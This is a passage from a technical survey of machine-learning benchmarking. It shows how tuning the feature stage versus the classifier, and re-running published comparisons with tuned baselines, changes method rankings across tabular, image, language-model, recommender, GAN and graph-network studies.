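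|---|---|---|
| Default features | D | C |
| Tuned features | F | B |

Let D be the score with neither stage tuned, C the score with only the classifier tuned, F the score with only the features tuned, and B the score with both tuned. Tuning the classifier alone gains C − D, and tuning the features alone gains F − D. The interaction between the stages is B − C − F + D, which is zero if the gain from tuning both equals the sum of the separate gains. To get B, the researcher has to tune the classifier again on the new features, because settings that suited the old ones may be poor for the new ones.

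A benchmark that tunes only classifiers measures C. Adamczyk and Ludynia's fingerprint experiment, which kept the random forest at its default settings, measured D and F. B can't be inferred from either, because the interaction between features and classifier can be positive or negative. To rank methods, the researcher compares them within each cell. A method may keep its lead when its rivals get either better features or a better classifier, but lose it when they get both.

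### Expert features on ten Kaggle datasets

The website Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions in which the organisers hide the test labels and rank entries by score. Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, reran ten of these competitions, each with between 4,209 and 595,212 training rows, and submitted their predictions to Kaggle for scoring.

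Each dataset has three versions. The standard version does little more than fill in missing values and remove constant columns, as most academic benchmarks do. The second uses the features from one of the competition's best solutions, such as combinations of two categories or the ratio of two columns. The third also uses the unlabelled test rows to compute some of those features, as the competitors had done on six of the datasets.

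Seven models ran on each version: three gradient boosting programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), three neural networks (FT-Transformer, MLP-PLR and ResNet), and GRANDE, a hybrid of trees and neural networks. Each model ran with its default settings, with 20 search trials and with 100. AutoGluon, an automated system that trains and combines many models, ran for up to ten hours per dataset. The score is the percentage of competition entries that a model would have beaten. Each of the four cells is an average of the published scores over the ten datasets, and the cells for the tuned classifier use the scores from 100 trials.

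| Model | Both default (D) | Classifier tuned (C) | Expert features (F) | Both (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 74.2 | 78.7 | 82.8 | 88.5 |
| XGBoost | 43.2 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 90.1 |
| LightGBM | 46.2 | 62.2 | 69.2 | 84.9 |
| MLP-PLR | 48.4 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 82.0 |
| FT-Transformer | 49.5 | 59.4 | 81.7 | 80.9 |
| GRANDE | 38.5 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 80.8 |
| ResNet | 40.7 | 44.4 | 58.1 | 62.3 |

CatBoost leads XGBoost by 31 points when both stages are at their defaults. Tuning the classifiers alone cuts the lead to 11 points, and expert features alone cut it to 14. With both, XGBoost is 1.6 points ahead, which is effectively a tie. A benchmark that improved only one stage would have kept CatBoost well ahead. XGBoost's two gains almost add up (the interaction is −3 points), so closing the gap doesn't depend on an interaction between them.

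More trials on the standard features would probably not have closed the gap. XGBoost averaged 64.0 after 20 trials, and the next 80 trials raised that by only 3.7 points. Expert features then raised it by another 22.

Tschalzev and colleagues conclude that rankings change considerably. The rank correlation between results with standard and expert features is 0.43, where 1 would mean an identical order. It is 0.31 between standard features and those computed with test rows, and 0.77 between the two expert versions. These figures seem to pool all the models and datasets, so they also reflect that some datasets became easier for every model. The order of the models' average scores changes much less. With tuned classifiers, CatBoost and XGBoost are the only two of the seven models that change places when the features change. AutoGluon's average rises from 73 to 84, but it falls from second to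 fourth when ranked with those seven. Rankings change more on individual datasets, and the best of the seven models is different on six of the ten, though sometimes by a tiny margin.

The percentages make small differences look large. Here are the four cells for a competition to predict which insurance quotes lead to a sale:

| Model | Both default | Classifier tuned | Expert features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
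| XGBoost | 31.9 | 91.1 | 35.4 | 99.0 |
| FT-Transformer | 47.0 | 52.7 | 94.8 | 98.6 |
| MLP-PLR | 41.8 | 52.7 | 39.3 | 98.2 |

On the same data, XGBoost seems to need classifier tuning, FT-Transformer better features, and MLP-PLR both. MLP-PLR gets slightly worse if only the features change, as in the invented example where a useful change looked harmful until the classifier was tuned. But all twelve AUROCs lie between 0.960 and 0.969, and the scores of the thousands of teams on the leaderboard were so close that a gain of 0.003 moved MLP-PLR past more than half of them. There are also no error bars, because Tschalzev and colleagues trained over 200,000 models and could not feasibly repeat the runs. On another dataset, tuning FT-Transformer on the expert features lowered its leaderboard position from 87.9 to 70.2, though its AUROC fell by only 0.001. The averages over ten datasets are therefore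 more trustworthy than any single result.

### Engineering new features is not the same as tuning settings

Feature engineering adds new columns to the data, whereas tuning picks values from a predefined list, such as a list of n-gram ranges or fingerprint radii. In the Kaggle experiment, the classifier got at most 100 automatic trials, while the features came from people who had worked on that one dataset during a competition. Tschalzev and colleagues also chose the solutions partly by their final rank on the same hidden test data, which favours features that happened to do well there. Their regression estimates an average gain of 20 points from feature engineering and 12.5 points from 100 trials of tuning, but the two involved very different amounts of effort, so the result doesn't show that a search over ordinary feature settings would gain as much as feature engineering did.

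Most of the expert solutions had also used tree-based models, so their features may suit boosting programs better than neural networks.

Choosing how to turn a categorical column, such as a product code, into numbers is closer to tuning than the rest of the experiment. One-hot encoding gives every category its own column of zeros and ones. Target encoding replaces each category with the average label of the training examples in it. On an insurance claims dataset, CatBoost beat all the other entries when each classifier used its built-in treatment of categories, while XGBoost beat only 40% of them. With target encoding, XGBoost reached 99%. On a car insurance dataset, one-hot encoding raised XGBoost from 69% to 99% and CatBoost from 71% to 97%. Changing this one setting thus improved results more than most classifier searches did, and the best encoding differed between the datasets.

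Much of CatBoost's lead on standard features comes from some of the feature engineering that the other models lacked: it computes target statistics and combines categories during training. Benchmarks that give every model the same raw table are therefore comparing CatBoost's feature engineering and classifier with the other models' classifiers alone.

The version that used test rows had the largest effect. In a competition about bank customers' transactions, XGBoost with default settings rose from 31% with ordinary expert features to 98.5% with features that reflected which values also occur in the test data. Many benchmarks would forbid this, and it is impossible when predictions have to be made one at a time, but it shows that the features can matter more than the model.

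*TabPrep* (Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) made feature engineering an option that a search can switch on or off. Its program automatically generates new columns, including ratios and products of numerical columns and target encodings of combined categories. The paper compared a classifier-only search with a joint search over features and classifier settings, using four models on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a benchmark for predictions from tables. Both searches tried 200 configurations per model, and a quarter of those in the joint search included the generated features. However, a single LightGBM run typically took six times as long with the new features.

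With the generated features, all four models improved on average. At least one of them beat the previous best result of any model on 24 of the 51 datasets, or 19 if the comparison includes two newer models, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2. The older TabPFN-2.5 overtook both in the overall ranking once it had the generated features. But the newer models did not get those features and might well regain the lead with them, so the new ranking partly reflects which models the researchers chose to improve.

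### When tuning the classifier was nearly enough

*SemiScope* (Shu, Xia and He, 2026) reports a similar comparison with nearly the opposite result. It covers security problems such as detecting phishing, with labels for only 10% of the training examples. The first stage of the pipeline assigns provisional labels to the other 90%, for example by copying the labels of similar examples. This stage differs from feature extraction but raises the same problem, because researchers often leave it at its default settings.

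The joint search had 100 trials to choose the labelling method and its settings, a filter for doubtful labels, a method for adding artificial examples of the rarer class, and the classifier and its settings. The control kept the labelling stage at its defaults and used 100 trials on the classifier alone, choosing among random forests, XGBoost and LightGBM. The score, the g-measure, ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if the classifier does well on both classes.

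On the phishing data, a default pipeline scored 87.7 and the joint search 96.1. The control, which tuned only the classifier on provisional labels from the same default method, reached 95.5. That is 93% of the 8.4-point gain, so most of the gain did not require joint optimisation. Over the five datasets, classifier tuning recovered a median of 86% of the joint search's gain over a default pipeline with a random forest. A statistical test ruled out a difference of more than one point between the two searches on four of the datasets, but was inconclusive on the phishing data.

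Shares of this kind can overlap, so the remaining 14% cannot simply be attributed to the first stage. For XGBoost on the Kaggle data, for example, classifier tuning alone recovers 52% of the combined gain and expert features alone recover 54%. The joint search also spread its 100 trials over many more settings, so a larger budget might have shown a difference between it and the control. Shu and colleagues did establish that, at this budget, a researcher gained little by searching the labelling stage too.

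Shu and colleagues also had to control for the decision threshold, the probability above which a classifier raises an alarm. The rarer class made up only 12% to 20% of the examples, and nearly all the tuned thresholds were below the usual 0.5. They therefore tuned the threshold for every method, including the default ones. If they had tuned it only for the joint search, its measured gain would have included the effect of an adjustment that any of the baselines could have used.

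### The same features with a different classifier

Radar images from the Cassini spacecraft show dunes, plains and lake basins on Saturn's moon Titan. Lee (2026), in *CETUS*, tested whether image encoders trained on pictures from Earth produce useful features for recognising this terrain. Each encoder is a neural network that turns an image into 768 numbers. DINOv2 was trained on ordinary photographs, CROMA on satellite radar and optical images, and DOFA on images from several kinds of satellite sensor. A fourth encoder was untrained, with random weights.

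Lee froze the encoders and fitted a linear classifier to their features in two ways. One used stochastic gradient descent for 100 passes through the data, without scaling the features or penalizing large weights. The other scaled every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fitted logistic regression with an L2 penalty and C = 1. The table gives macro-F1 scores in percent, averaged over five regions of Titan.

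| Encoder | Gradient descent, unscaled | Logistic regression, scaled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 37.71 | 36.81 | −0.90 |
| CROMA | 35.26 | 39.34 | +4.08 |
| DOFA | 29.04 | 35.91 | +6.87 |
| Untrained | 7.97 | 27.28 | +19.31 |

DINOv2 comes first with one classifier and CROMA with the other, although each model's features stay the same. A paper that reported only the first column could have concluded that training on photographs prepares a model for Titan better than training on radar images, and one that reported only the second could have concluded the opposite. Each lead is about 2.5 points, similar to the variation between regions, so neither conclusion would be very secure.

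Classifiers trained by gradient descent on the untrained encoder's features put at least 95.8% of the images in every test region into a single class, so the features looked almost worthless. Logistic regression on the same features predicted all six classes, and DINOv2's advantage over the untrained encoder shrank from 30 points to under 10. Lee also tested conventional features, such as texture and brightness, which scored 33.67 with logistic regression. DOFA beats them by 2.2 points when both use the same classifier, but it would have lost by 4.6 if Lee had kept gradient descent for DOFA and used logistic regression only for the conventional features.

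In principle, scaling cannot help a linear classifier, because every classifier on the scaled features has an exact counterpart on the original ones. If the scaled feature is z = (x − m)/s, then

w·z + b = (w/s)·x + (b − w·m/s).

In practice the scaling matters a great deal, as it probably did for Laplacian Eigenmaps on BlogCatalog. For a feature with s = 0.01, the counterpart needs a weight 100 times as large, and an L2 penalty on that weight would be 10,000 times as large. Gradient descent may also take far too long to reach such a weight. Since Lee's gradient descent had no penalty, unfinished training is a plausible reason for the untrained encoder's poor score. But the scaling, the fitting procedure and the penalty all changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Lee did not tune either classifier, so proper tuning could produce a third ranking.

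*When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (Lafrance, 2026) describes how a weak classifier in the baseline nearly led to a false discovery. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables. It classifies new rows by comparing them with labelled examples, without further training. Lafrance combined one such model, TabICL, with a small network that first brings each class's features closer together, and applied the same pipeline to 95 datasets of images, sound, speech, text, molecules, time series and tables.

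In an early version of the study, the baseline was an untuned linear classifier on the same frozen features. The new pipeline beat it by 41 percentage points on three audio datasets, which looked like a special strength. Lafrance then added a baseline that used XGBoost on the same features, with 50 tuning trials, and the 41-point gains disappeared. The features already contained the information, but the linear classifier could not use it. This correction changed both the type of classifier and its tuning, so the 41 points can't all be attributed to tuning. A linear classifier might have stayed far behind even with its regularization parameter C tuned.

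Some smaller gains remained, all on audio datasets. Of the 35 datasets in the main comparison across data types, 30 showed almost no gain over the best baseline, and the other five gained 12.6 points on average. Four of those five use short, hand-designed summaries of the sound's frequencies. On ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds, the pipeline clearly beats the baseline with hand-designed summaries, but not with features from AST, a pretrained audio network. A benchmark that used only one kind of feature would therefore have misled readers about how much the new classifier helps.

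### Why the deciding stage differs

Improving the features mattered more on average in the Kaggle experiment, while the classifier accounted for most of the difference in the experiments on security, Titan and audio. These results are compatible because the studies started from different defaults and allowed different changes to the first stage.

The gain from changing both stages depends heavily on the quality of the defaults. On the Kaggle data, it was 47 points for XGBoost but only 14 for CatBoost, which starts with a better treatment of categories and sets its learning rate to suit the dataset. On Titan, the default that failed was in how the classifier was fitted. The features didn't need fixing, and trying more encoders with the same gradient descent would have penalised any that produced awkwardly scaled features.

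It also matters whether the classifier can make up for what the features lack. Boosted trees can combine several columns by splitting on one after another, so a tuned XGBoost could use audio summaries on which a linear classifier did poorly. Trees have more trouble reproducing a ratio of two columns, the kind of feature that TabPrep adds, because each split uses only one column. Changing the features is therefore most likely to produce a large gain when the default features omit information, as single-word counts omit word order, or present it in a form that the classifier handles badly.

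The difference between TabPrep and SemiScope probably has a similar cause. TabPrep adds columns that models can't easily derive themselves. SemiScope's first stage changes the provisional labels rather than the columns, and a well-tuned forest or boosting program may tolerate some wrong labels. The searches also differ, since three quarters of the configurations with TabPrep are ordinary classifier trials, so the joint search risks little if the new features don't help. Every SemiScope trial also includes settings for the labelling stage.

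Dataset size is the least certain of these conditions. The three non-linear models that used TabPrep gained more on the 15 datasets with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows than on the full benchmark, which makes sense if more data help a model tell useful new columns from accidental ones. But those 15 datasets differ from the others in ways besides size. Poor tuning can also create an apparent effect of size, as Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*. In an earlier benchmark of 36 datasets, the ratio of rows to columns correlated at 0.73 with the performance gap between the best neural network and the best tree-based model. The correlation fell to −0.02 when they tuned each model on the same features for 100 trials with five-fold cross-validation.

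## Published comparisons repeated with tuned baselines

When a paper reports that a new method beats an old one, other researchers can test whether the lead depends on tuning. They repeat the comparison on the same data, give the old method a proper search and see whether it still loses. Let N and O be the published scores of the new and old methods, with higher scores better, and N′ and O′ their scores in the repeat. The lead is now

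N′ − O′ = (N − O) + (N′ − N) − (O′ − O).

It shrinks only if the old method gains more from the repeat than the new one.

Repeating a comparison with tuned baselines can show that a published claim depended on a weak baseline, but not that the new idea is worthless, because the method may still win on other data or with a larger budget. Tuning also doesn't always account for the whole change in scores. Researchers who repeat a comparison often make other changes that can affect the scores, such as rewriting the code, drawing new data splits or using a different network.

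### Defaults that reverse a ranking

*On the Use of Default Parameter Settings in the Empirical Evaluation* (Bagnall and Cawley, 2018) opens with real results presented through a fictional scientist, Dr Bunsen Honeydew. He compares a supposedly new classifier, in fact a simple neural network, with three others on a suite of benchmark datasets. He sets every kernel and regularization parameter of the three rivals to 1, and his classifier ranks first, with a statistically significant lead over two of them. When his assistant repeats the experiment but tunes the rivals by cross-validation for each train-test split, the same classifier ranks last.

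Bagnall and Cawley's main experiment compares two versions of the support vector machine in the software package Weka. One uses a linear kernel, which draws straight boundaries between classes. The other uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved ones. With suitable settings, the RBF kernel closely imitates a linear kernel, so it should do about as well or better. They ran both on 121 datasets with 30 random splits each. At Weka's default settings, the linear kernel won on 101 datasets, lost on 12 and led by over 12 points of accuracy on average. After tuning, the RBF kernel won on 77 datasets and led by 2.8 points. Tuning raised the linear kernel's accuracy by 1.8 points and the RBF kernel's by 16.5.

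The search tried 625 configurations for the RBF kernel and only 25 for the linear one, which Bagnall and Cawley acknowledge as a bias. This bias probably matters little, because the linear kernel has only one setting to tune. Weka's defaults for the RBF kernel are C = 1 and gamma = 0.01. The search mostly chose high values of C and middling values of gamma, and Bagnall and Cawley suggest C = 256 and gamma = 0.25 as better defaults.

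A poor default can also make a good method rank low. Rotation forest is an ensemble of decision trees, each trained on a transformed version of the columns. Its usual default is only ten trees. An earlier study of 179 classifiers on the same datasets had ranked it 15th. With 50 trees or more, it beat the tuned RBF support vector machine on 65% of the datasets, and after tuning it was significantly more accurate than both the support vector machine and the random forest. The margin over the support vector machine was small (mean 1.2 points, median about 0.5).

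Random forests usually gain little from tuning, but two versions ranked far apart in that earlier comparison. A version in the statistics software R came fifth and Weka's came 25th. The only apparent difference was how many columns a tree may consider at each split, which was the square root of the total in R and roughly its base-2 logarithm in Weka. With 100 columns, that means ten in R and six or seven in Weka. When Bagnall and Cawley ran Weka's forest with each rule, the square root performed significantly better. Many of the 179 classifiers in the ranking were close together, so a small but consistent difference can move a classifier twenty places.

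### How much each side gains from a second search

By 2017, two newer designs had overtaken the LSTM in published language-model results. The recurrent highway network applies several processing steps to each word, and the NAS cell was found by an automated search through thousands of candidate designs. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned all three with the same search program, which varied the learning rate, the regularization and the share of parameters used for word vectors. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

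The table gives test perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of 1/60 would have a perplexity of 60, so lower is better.

| Model | Published, 24–28 million parameters | Retuned, 24 million | Retuned, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 63.5 |
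| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 62.7 |

The LSTM moves from last to first, improving by 10.7 points, while the highway network improves by 3.2 and the NAS cell by 4.3. Even the small LSTM beats the best published NAS result, 62.4, which came from a model with 54 million parameters. Melis and colleagues can't rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but they think it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it extensively, which is hard to avoid when developing a new model. They retrained the best configurations with different random seeds and concluded that a gap of one point is reliable. The LSTM's lead over the NAS cell is slightly larger than that, at 1.4 points.

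Settings borrowed from another dataset can be nearly as harmful as defaults. Earlier researchers had usually tuned on the Penn Treebank and reused those settings on Wikitext-2, which is about twice the size. Melis and colleagues tried this with a one-layer LSTM of 24 million parameters and got a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2. Tuning it on Wikitext-2 lowered the perplexity to 65.9. The highway network and the NAS cell, also tuned on Wikitext-2, scored 75.6 and 69.8, so tuning the LSTM there moved it from last place to first among the three.

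On a third dataset, where the models predict single characters, the published highway network still beat the tuned LSTM, with 1.27 bits per character against 1.30. Melis and colleagues had trained their LSTM for only about a tenth as long, which probably explains the difference.

*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) independently supports the main finding. It reported a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank with a standard LSTM, using different regularization and a different training procedure. Because the two groups used different methods, the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one group's hyperparameter search.

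The imbalance is even clearer in image classification with very few examples. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) compared eight specialised methods with an ordinary network trained with the ordinary loss function. The six datasets included birds, satellite images, skin lesions and medieval handwriting, with 30 to 80 training images per class. Every method got 100 to 250 tuning trials per dataset, scored on validation images. The ordinary network averaged 67.9% accuracy and beat all the specialised methods except Harmonic Networks, which build their filters from fixed wave patterns and averaged 68.7%. The next best specialised method averaged 64.9%.

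Brigato and colleagues then compared their scores with published ones for similar set-ups. With 50 images per class from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, two earlier papers had reported 46.5% and 52.2% for the ordinary baseline network. Brigato and colleagues got 58.2%. On a similar sample of ImageNet, the baseline rose from 26.4% to 45.0%. Among the specialised methods, one lost about half a point, Harmonic Networks lost about two, and a third gained about five. Harmonic Networks' published lead over the baseline on CIFAR-10 had been about six points, but in the repeat it trailed by 1.7. The samples differ between papers and the new test images are slightly harder, but neither can explain why the baseline improved by 6 to 18 points while the specialised methods changed much less.

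Much of the baseline's gain came from tuning weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Common defaults for the learning rate and weight decay gave about 46% on the CIFAR-10 sample, 12 points below the best combination. Some earlier researchers tuned the learning rate but fixed weight decay at a value that suits large datasets. Brigato and colleagues found that this left the network about as far from its best score as using defaults for both.

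The repeat may slightly favour the baseline. Brigato and colleagues chose the training length and the number of trials from preliminary experiments with the ordinary network, and for methods with extra settings, the same number of trials had to cover a larger search space. Harmonic Networks still won on four of the six datasets, by 0.8 to 3.2 points.

### Weak scores that later papers copied

An under-tuned baseline does more damage when other researchers quote its score instead of running it again. This happened in metric learning, which trains a network to give images of the same class similar vectors. Two classic loss functions served as baselines. The contrastive loss pulls pairs of matching images together and pushes other pairs apart. The triplet loss takes an image a, a second image p of the same class and a third image n of another class, and minimises

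max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

where d is the distance between two vectors. The loss falls to zero once the non-matching image is further away than the matching one by at least the margin m.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that many papers reported accuracies more than twice that of the contrastive loss. They traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper whose code used only N/2 pairs from each batch of N images, so a batch of 32 would contribute 16 of its 496 possible pairs. The code also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value tends to be around 0.1. Most later papers kept citing the low numbers.

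Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 loss functions on the same network. They searched for each function's best settings in 50 trials with four-fold cross-validation, then trained the network ten times with those settings. The score below reaches its maximum of 100 when an image's nearest neighbours are exactly the other images of its class.

| Loss function (year) | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
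| Contrastive (2006) | 26.5 | 24.9 | 44.4 |
| Triplet (2006) | 23.7 | 23.0 | 43.4 |
| CosFace (2018) | 26.7 | 27.6 | 46.9 |
| FastAP (2019) | 23.5 | 23.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-similarity (2019) | 24.7 | 28.1 | 45.8 |
| ArcFace (2019) | 26.5 | 27.2 | 47.4 |

Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend since 2006 as relatively flat. That fits the results on bird images, where the contrastive loss is within 0.2 points of the best. On cars and products, the best newer losses lead it by about three points, which is well outside the confidence intervals and a relative improvement of 13% on cars and 7% on products. The progress was real but far smaller than the published comparisons suggested. Metric-learning papers had consistently left out CosFace and ArcFace, two of the strongest losses here, which come from face recognition.

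Differences in pretrained networks, as well as in tuning, inflated the reported gains. One widely cited 2017 paper used a newer pretrained network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, 48.7% of the bird images had a matching nearest neighbour with the newer network, against 41.1% with the competitors' network. For the cars, the figures were 43.5% and 33.9%, so the method began with a lead of about eight points on birds and ten on cars.

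Recommender systems had a similar problem. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 conference papers that proposed neural networks for recommending items to users. They could reproduce only seven. They compared those seven with simple baselines, each tuned with 35 search trials, and found that six often lost to at least one baseline.

One of these baselines recommends items similar to those the user already liked. Each item i has a vector rᵢ of its users' ratings, and the similarity of two items is

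s(i, j) = rᵢ·rⱼ / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖ + h).

The constant h lowers the similarity of items with few ratings. The method also has a neighbourhood size k and can weight ratings by tf-idf, as a text classifier weights words. An influential 2017 paper on NeuMF, a neural method, included this baseline but varied only k. The table gives the hit rate, the share of test cases in which the held-out item appears among the top five recommendations.

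| Method | Pinterest | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Item similarity, tuned | 0.710 | 0.483 |
| Best simple baseline, tuned | 0.711 | 0.492 |
| NeuMF | 0.702 | 0.549 |
| SLIM (linear model), tuned | not tested | 0.559 |

The tuned baseline slightly outperforms NeuMF on Pinterest. On MovieLens it is still more than six points behind, a gap that no plausible amount of extra tuning would close. The old method that beats NeuMF on MovieLens is SLIM, a linear model from 2011, so choosing the right baseline mattered more in this case than tuning the weak one. Several later papers still used NeuMF as their state-of-the-art baseline.

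Tuning did not explain every failure. On one dataset of product reviews, recommending the most popular items to everyone, a baseline with nothing to tune, had a hit rate of 0.543, compared with 0.420 for a neural memory network. Another neural method, SpectralCF, led by a huge margin on the train-test split its inventors had published, but fell slightly below the popularity baseline on new random splits. The distribution of item popularity in the published test set looked nothing like what a random split would produce. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues asked the inventors why but received no explanation.

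They ran most of the neural methods at their inventors' settings without searching for better ones. This is reasonable when the data are the same, though a new search might have helped some of the methods. The old methods also had several chances in the count of six out of seven, because a neural method counted as beaten if any one baseline outperformed it. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches.

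### New methods that kept a lead

The seventh neural recommender, Mult-VAE, beat every simple baseline by 10% to 20%. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues then tuned SLIM as a stronger baseline. On Netflix film ratings, Mult-VAE still found more of the relevant items than SLIM, with 26.3% against 25.5% in the top 20 recommendations and 41.4% against 40.0% in the top 50. The two were practically equal on a measure that also rewards putting relevant items near the top of the list, with SLIM slightly ahead for lists of 20.

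Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, repeated the comparison for image generators. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. By 2017 researchers had proposed many new loss functions for GANs. Lucic and colleagues gave seven versions the same network architecture and tried 100 random configurations of each on four datasets, then retrained the best configuration 50 times. The whole study took the equivalent of almost seven years of computing on a single graphics card. The scores measure the distance between generated and real images in the feature space of a trained classifier, so lower is better. The standard deviations are over the repeated runs.

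| Version | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |

Lucic and colleagues report no evidence that any version consistently outperforms the non-saturating GAN, which dates from the original GAN paper. In their table, however, the newer Wasserstein GAN has a better average than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, and the difference is several standard deviations on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA's celebrity faces. No version is best on every dataset. Adding a gradient penalty to the Wasserstein GAN gives by far the best faces and the worst handwritten digits of the three.

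Their stronger argument is that, with enough compute, a supposedly worse GAN could overtake a better one that had a smaller search, as in the invented example of methods A and B. Lucic and colleagues also narrowed the search ranges on Fashion-MNIST and reused them on the other datasets with 50 trials. The non-saturating GAN's ranges carried over well, while the Wasserstein GAN was more sensitive to the change, so someone with little compute might still prefer the older non-saturating GAN. Lucic and colleagues chose the configurations by comparing generated images with the test images, which makes all the scores somewhat too good. A larger architecture could also produce bigger differences between the versions.

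### Graph networks and a fair protocol

Researchers have repeated comparisons of graph neural networks several times, which has influenced how later papers tune baselines. In *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019) first checked how earlier papers had measured accuracy. The published scores for GIN were validation accuracies, which are open to selection bias. For two other networks, it was unclear whether the scores came from validation or test data.

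Their protocol, which Adamczyk and Czech later used to judge the Local Topological Profile, works as follows:

1. Split the dataset into ten parts with the same class proportions, and set one part aside for testing.
2. Divide the other nine into 90% for training and 10% for validation.
3. Train every configuration in the grid and keep the one with the best validation score.
4. Train that configuration three more times on the nine parts, holding out a random tenth to decide when to stop, and average the three test scores.
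5. Repeat with each of the ten parts as the test set, and average the results.

Each round can select different settings, so the final score measures a method together with its tuning procedure. All the methods use the same splits and the same node features. The grids contain 32 to 72 configurations. With 72 configurations, the protocol needs 10 × 72 + 10 × 3 = 750 training runs for one method on one dataset. The whole study took more than 47,000 training runs.

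Errica and colleagues compared five graph networks with baselines that ignore the links. For most of the chemical datasets, the baseline counts the atoms of each type and feeds the counts to a small neural network. It scored 78.4% on DD, against 76.6% for the best graph network, and 75.8% against 73.7% on PROTEINS. A similar baseline led by more than five points on ENZYMES. The scores vary by two to eight points between test parts, so the leads on DD and PROTEINS are uncertain, but there is no sign that the graph networks benefited from using the links on these three datasets. They clearly did benefit on NCI1, where GIN scored 80.0% and the baseline 69.8%, with standard deviations of about two points or less.

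The choice of node features changed the rankings on social networks, where the nodes have no features of their own. On IMDB-B, when every node got the same uninformative value, the baseline came last with 50.7%, while the best graph network scored 69.9%. Using each node's degree as its feature raised the baseline to 70.8%, which put it second, 0.4 points behind GIN. Graph networks can work out the degrees from the links, which the baseline ignores, so giving all methods the same blank features favoured the graph networks.

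### Did graph transformers need long range?

Ordinary graph networks pass information only between linked nodes, one step per layer. Graph transformers let every node attend to every other, which should help when distant nodes matter. The 2022 Long Range Graph Benchmark seemed to confirm a large advantage for transformers. In *Where Did the Gap Go?*, Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023) retuned three ordinary networks and a transformer called GPS under the same limit of 500,000 parameters. The table compares the best ordinary network with GPS before and after retuning.

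| Dataset (metric) | Best ordinary network | GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func (average precision, %) | 60.7 → 68.6 | 65.4 → 65.3 |
| Peptides-struct (error, lower is better) | 0.336 → 0.246 | 0.250 → 0.251 |
| PascalVOC-SP (F1, %) | 28.7 → 38.8 | 37.5 → 44.4 |
| COCO-SP (F1, %) | 26.4 → 29.2 | 34.1 → 38.8 |

On the two peptide datasets, all three ordinary networks overtook GPS, which did not improve. Tönshoff and colleagues ran a very small search, with at most 12 configurations for an ordinary network and 14 for GPS. They started from one configuration, varied five settings one at a time and then combined the best values.

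The original ordinary networks ended in a single linear layer, which turned the learned representation into a prediction. Replacing only that layer with a two-layer network closed almost the whole gap on Peptides-struct. The final layer acts as the downstream classifier, so the benchmark had in effect compared representations using a classifier too simple for some of them. GPS was less sensitive to this change because its earlier layers can already process information about the whole molecule.

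The transformer GPS kept its lead on PascalVOC-SP and COCO-SP, whose graphs represent regions of photographs. After better tuning of both GPS and the baselines, its lead shrank from 8.8 points to 5.6 on PascalVOC-SP but grew from 7.7 to 9.6 on COCO-SP.

Much of the improvement on photographs came from scaling the input features, which nearly all earlier papers had not done. For GPS and two of the ordinary networks, scaling accounted for at least half of the gain on PascalVOC-SP. The previous leader on that dataset, CRaWl, had scored 45.9% and was the only method with scaled inputs. Once GPS also had scaled inputs, it came within 1.5 points of CRaWl. Three of the four researchers who repeated the comparison had helped to invent CRaWl, so their work reduced their own method's lead.

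On the benchmark's fifth dataset, the scoring code affected how the models ranked. The task is to predict which distant atoms in a molecule are in contact, and the score depends on how high the correct atom ranks among the candidates. After tuning, GPS had no advantage under the original scoring. When Tönshoff and colleagues removed the other correct answers and the atom whose contact was being predicted from the candidates, GPS took a slight lead, although the predictions were unchanged.

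They suggest that the peptide tasks don't need long-range information or that transformers are no better at using it. The molecular fingerprints described earlier support the first explanation, at least for Peptides-func. ECFP records only small local pieces of a molecule, yet the version that counts them scored higher than any network in this comparison. In *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a formal measure of range to examine how much such tasks and networks depend on distant nodes.

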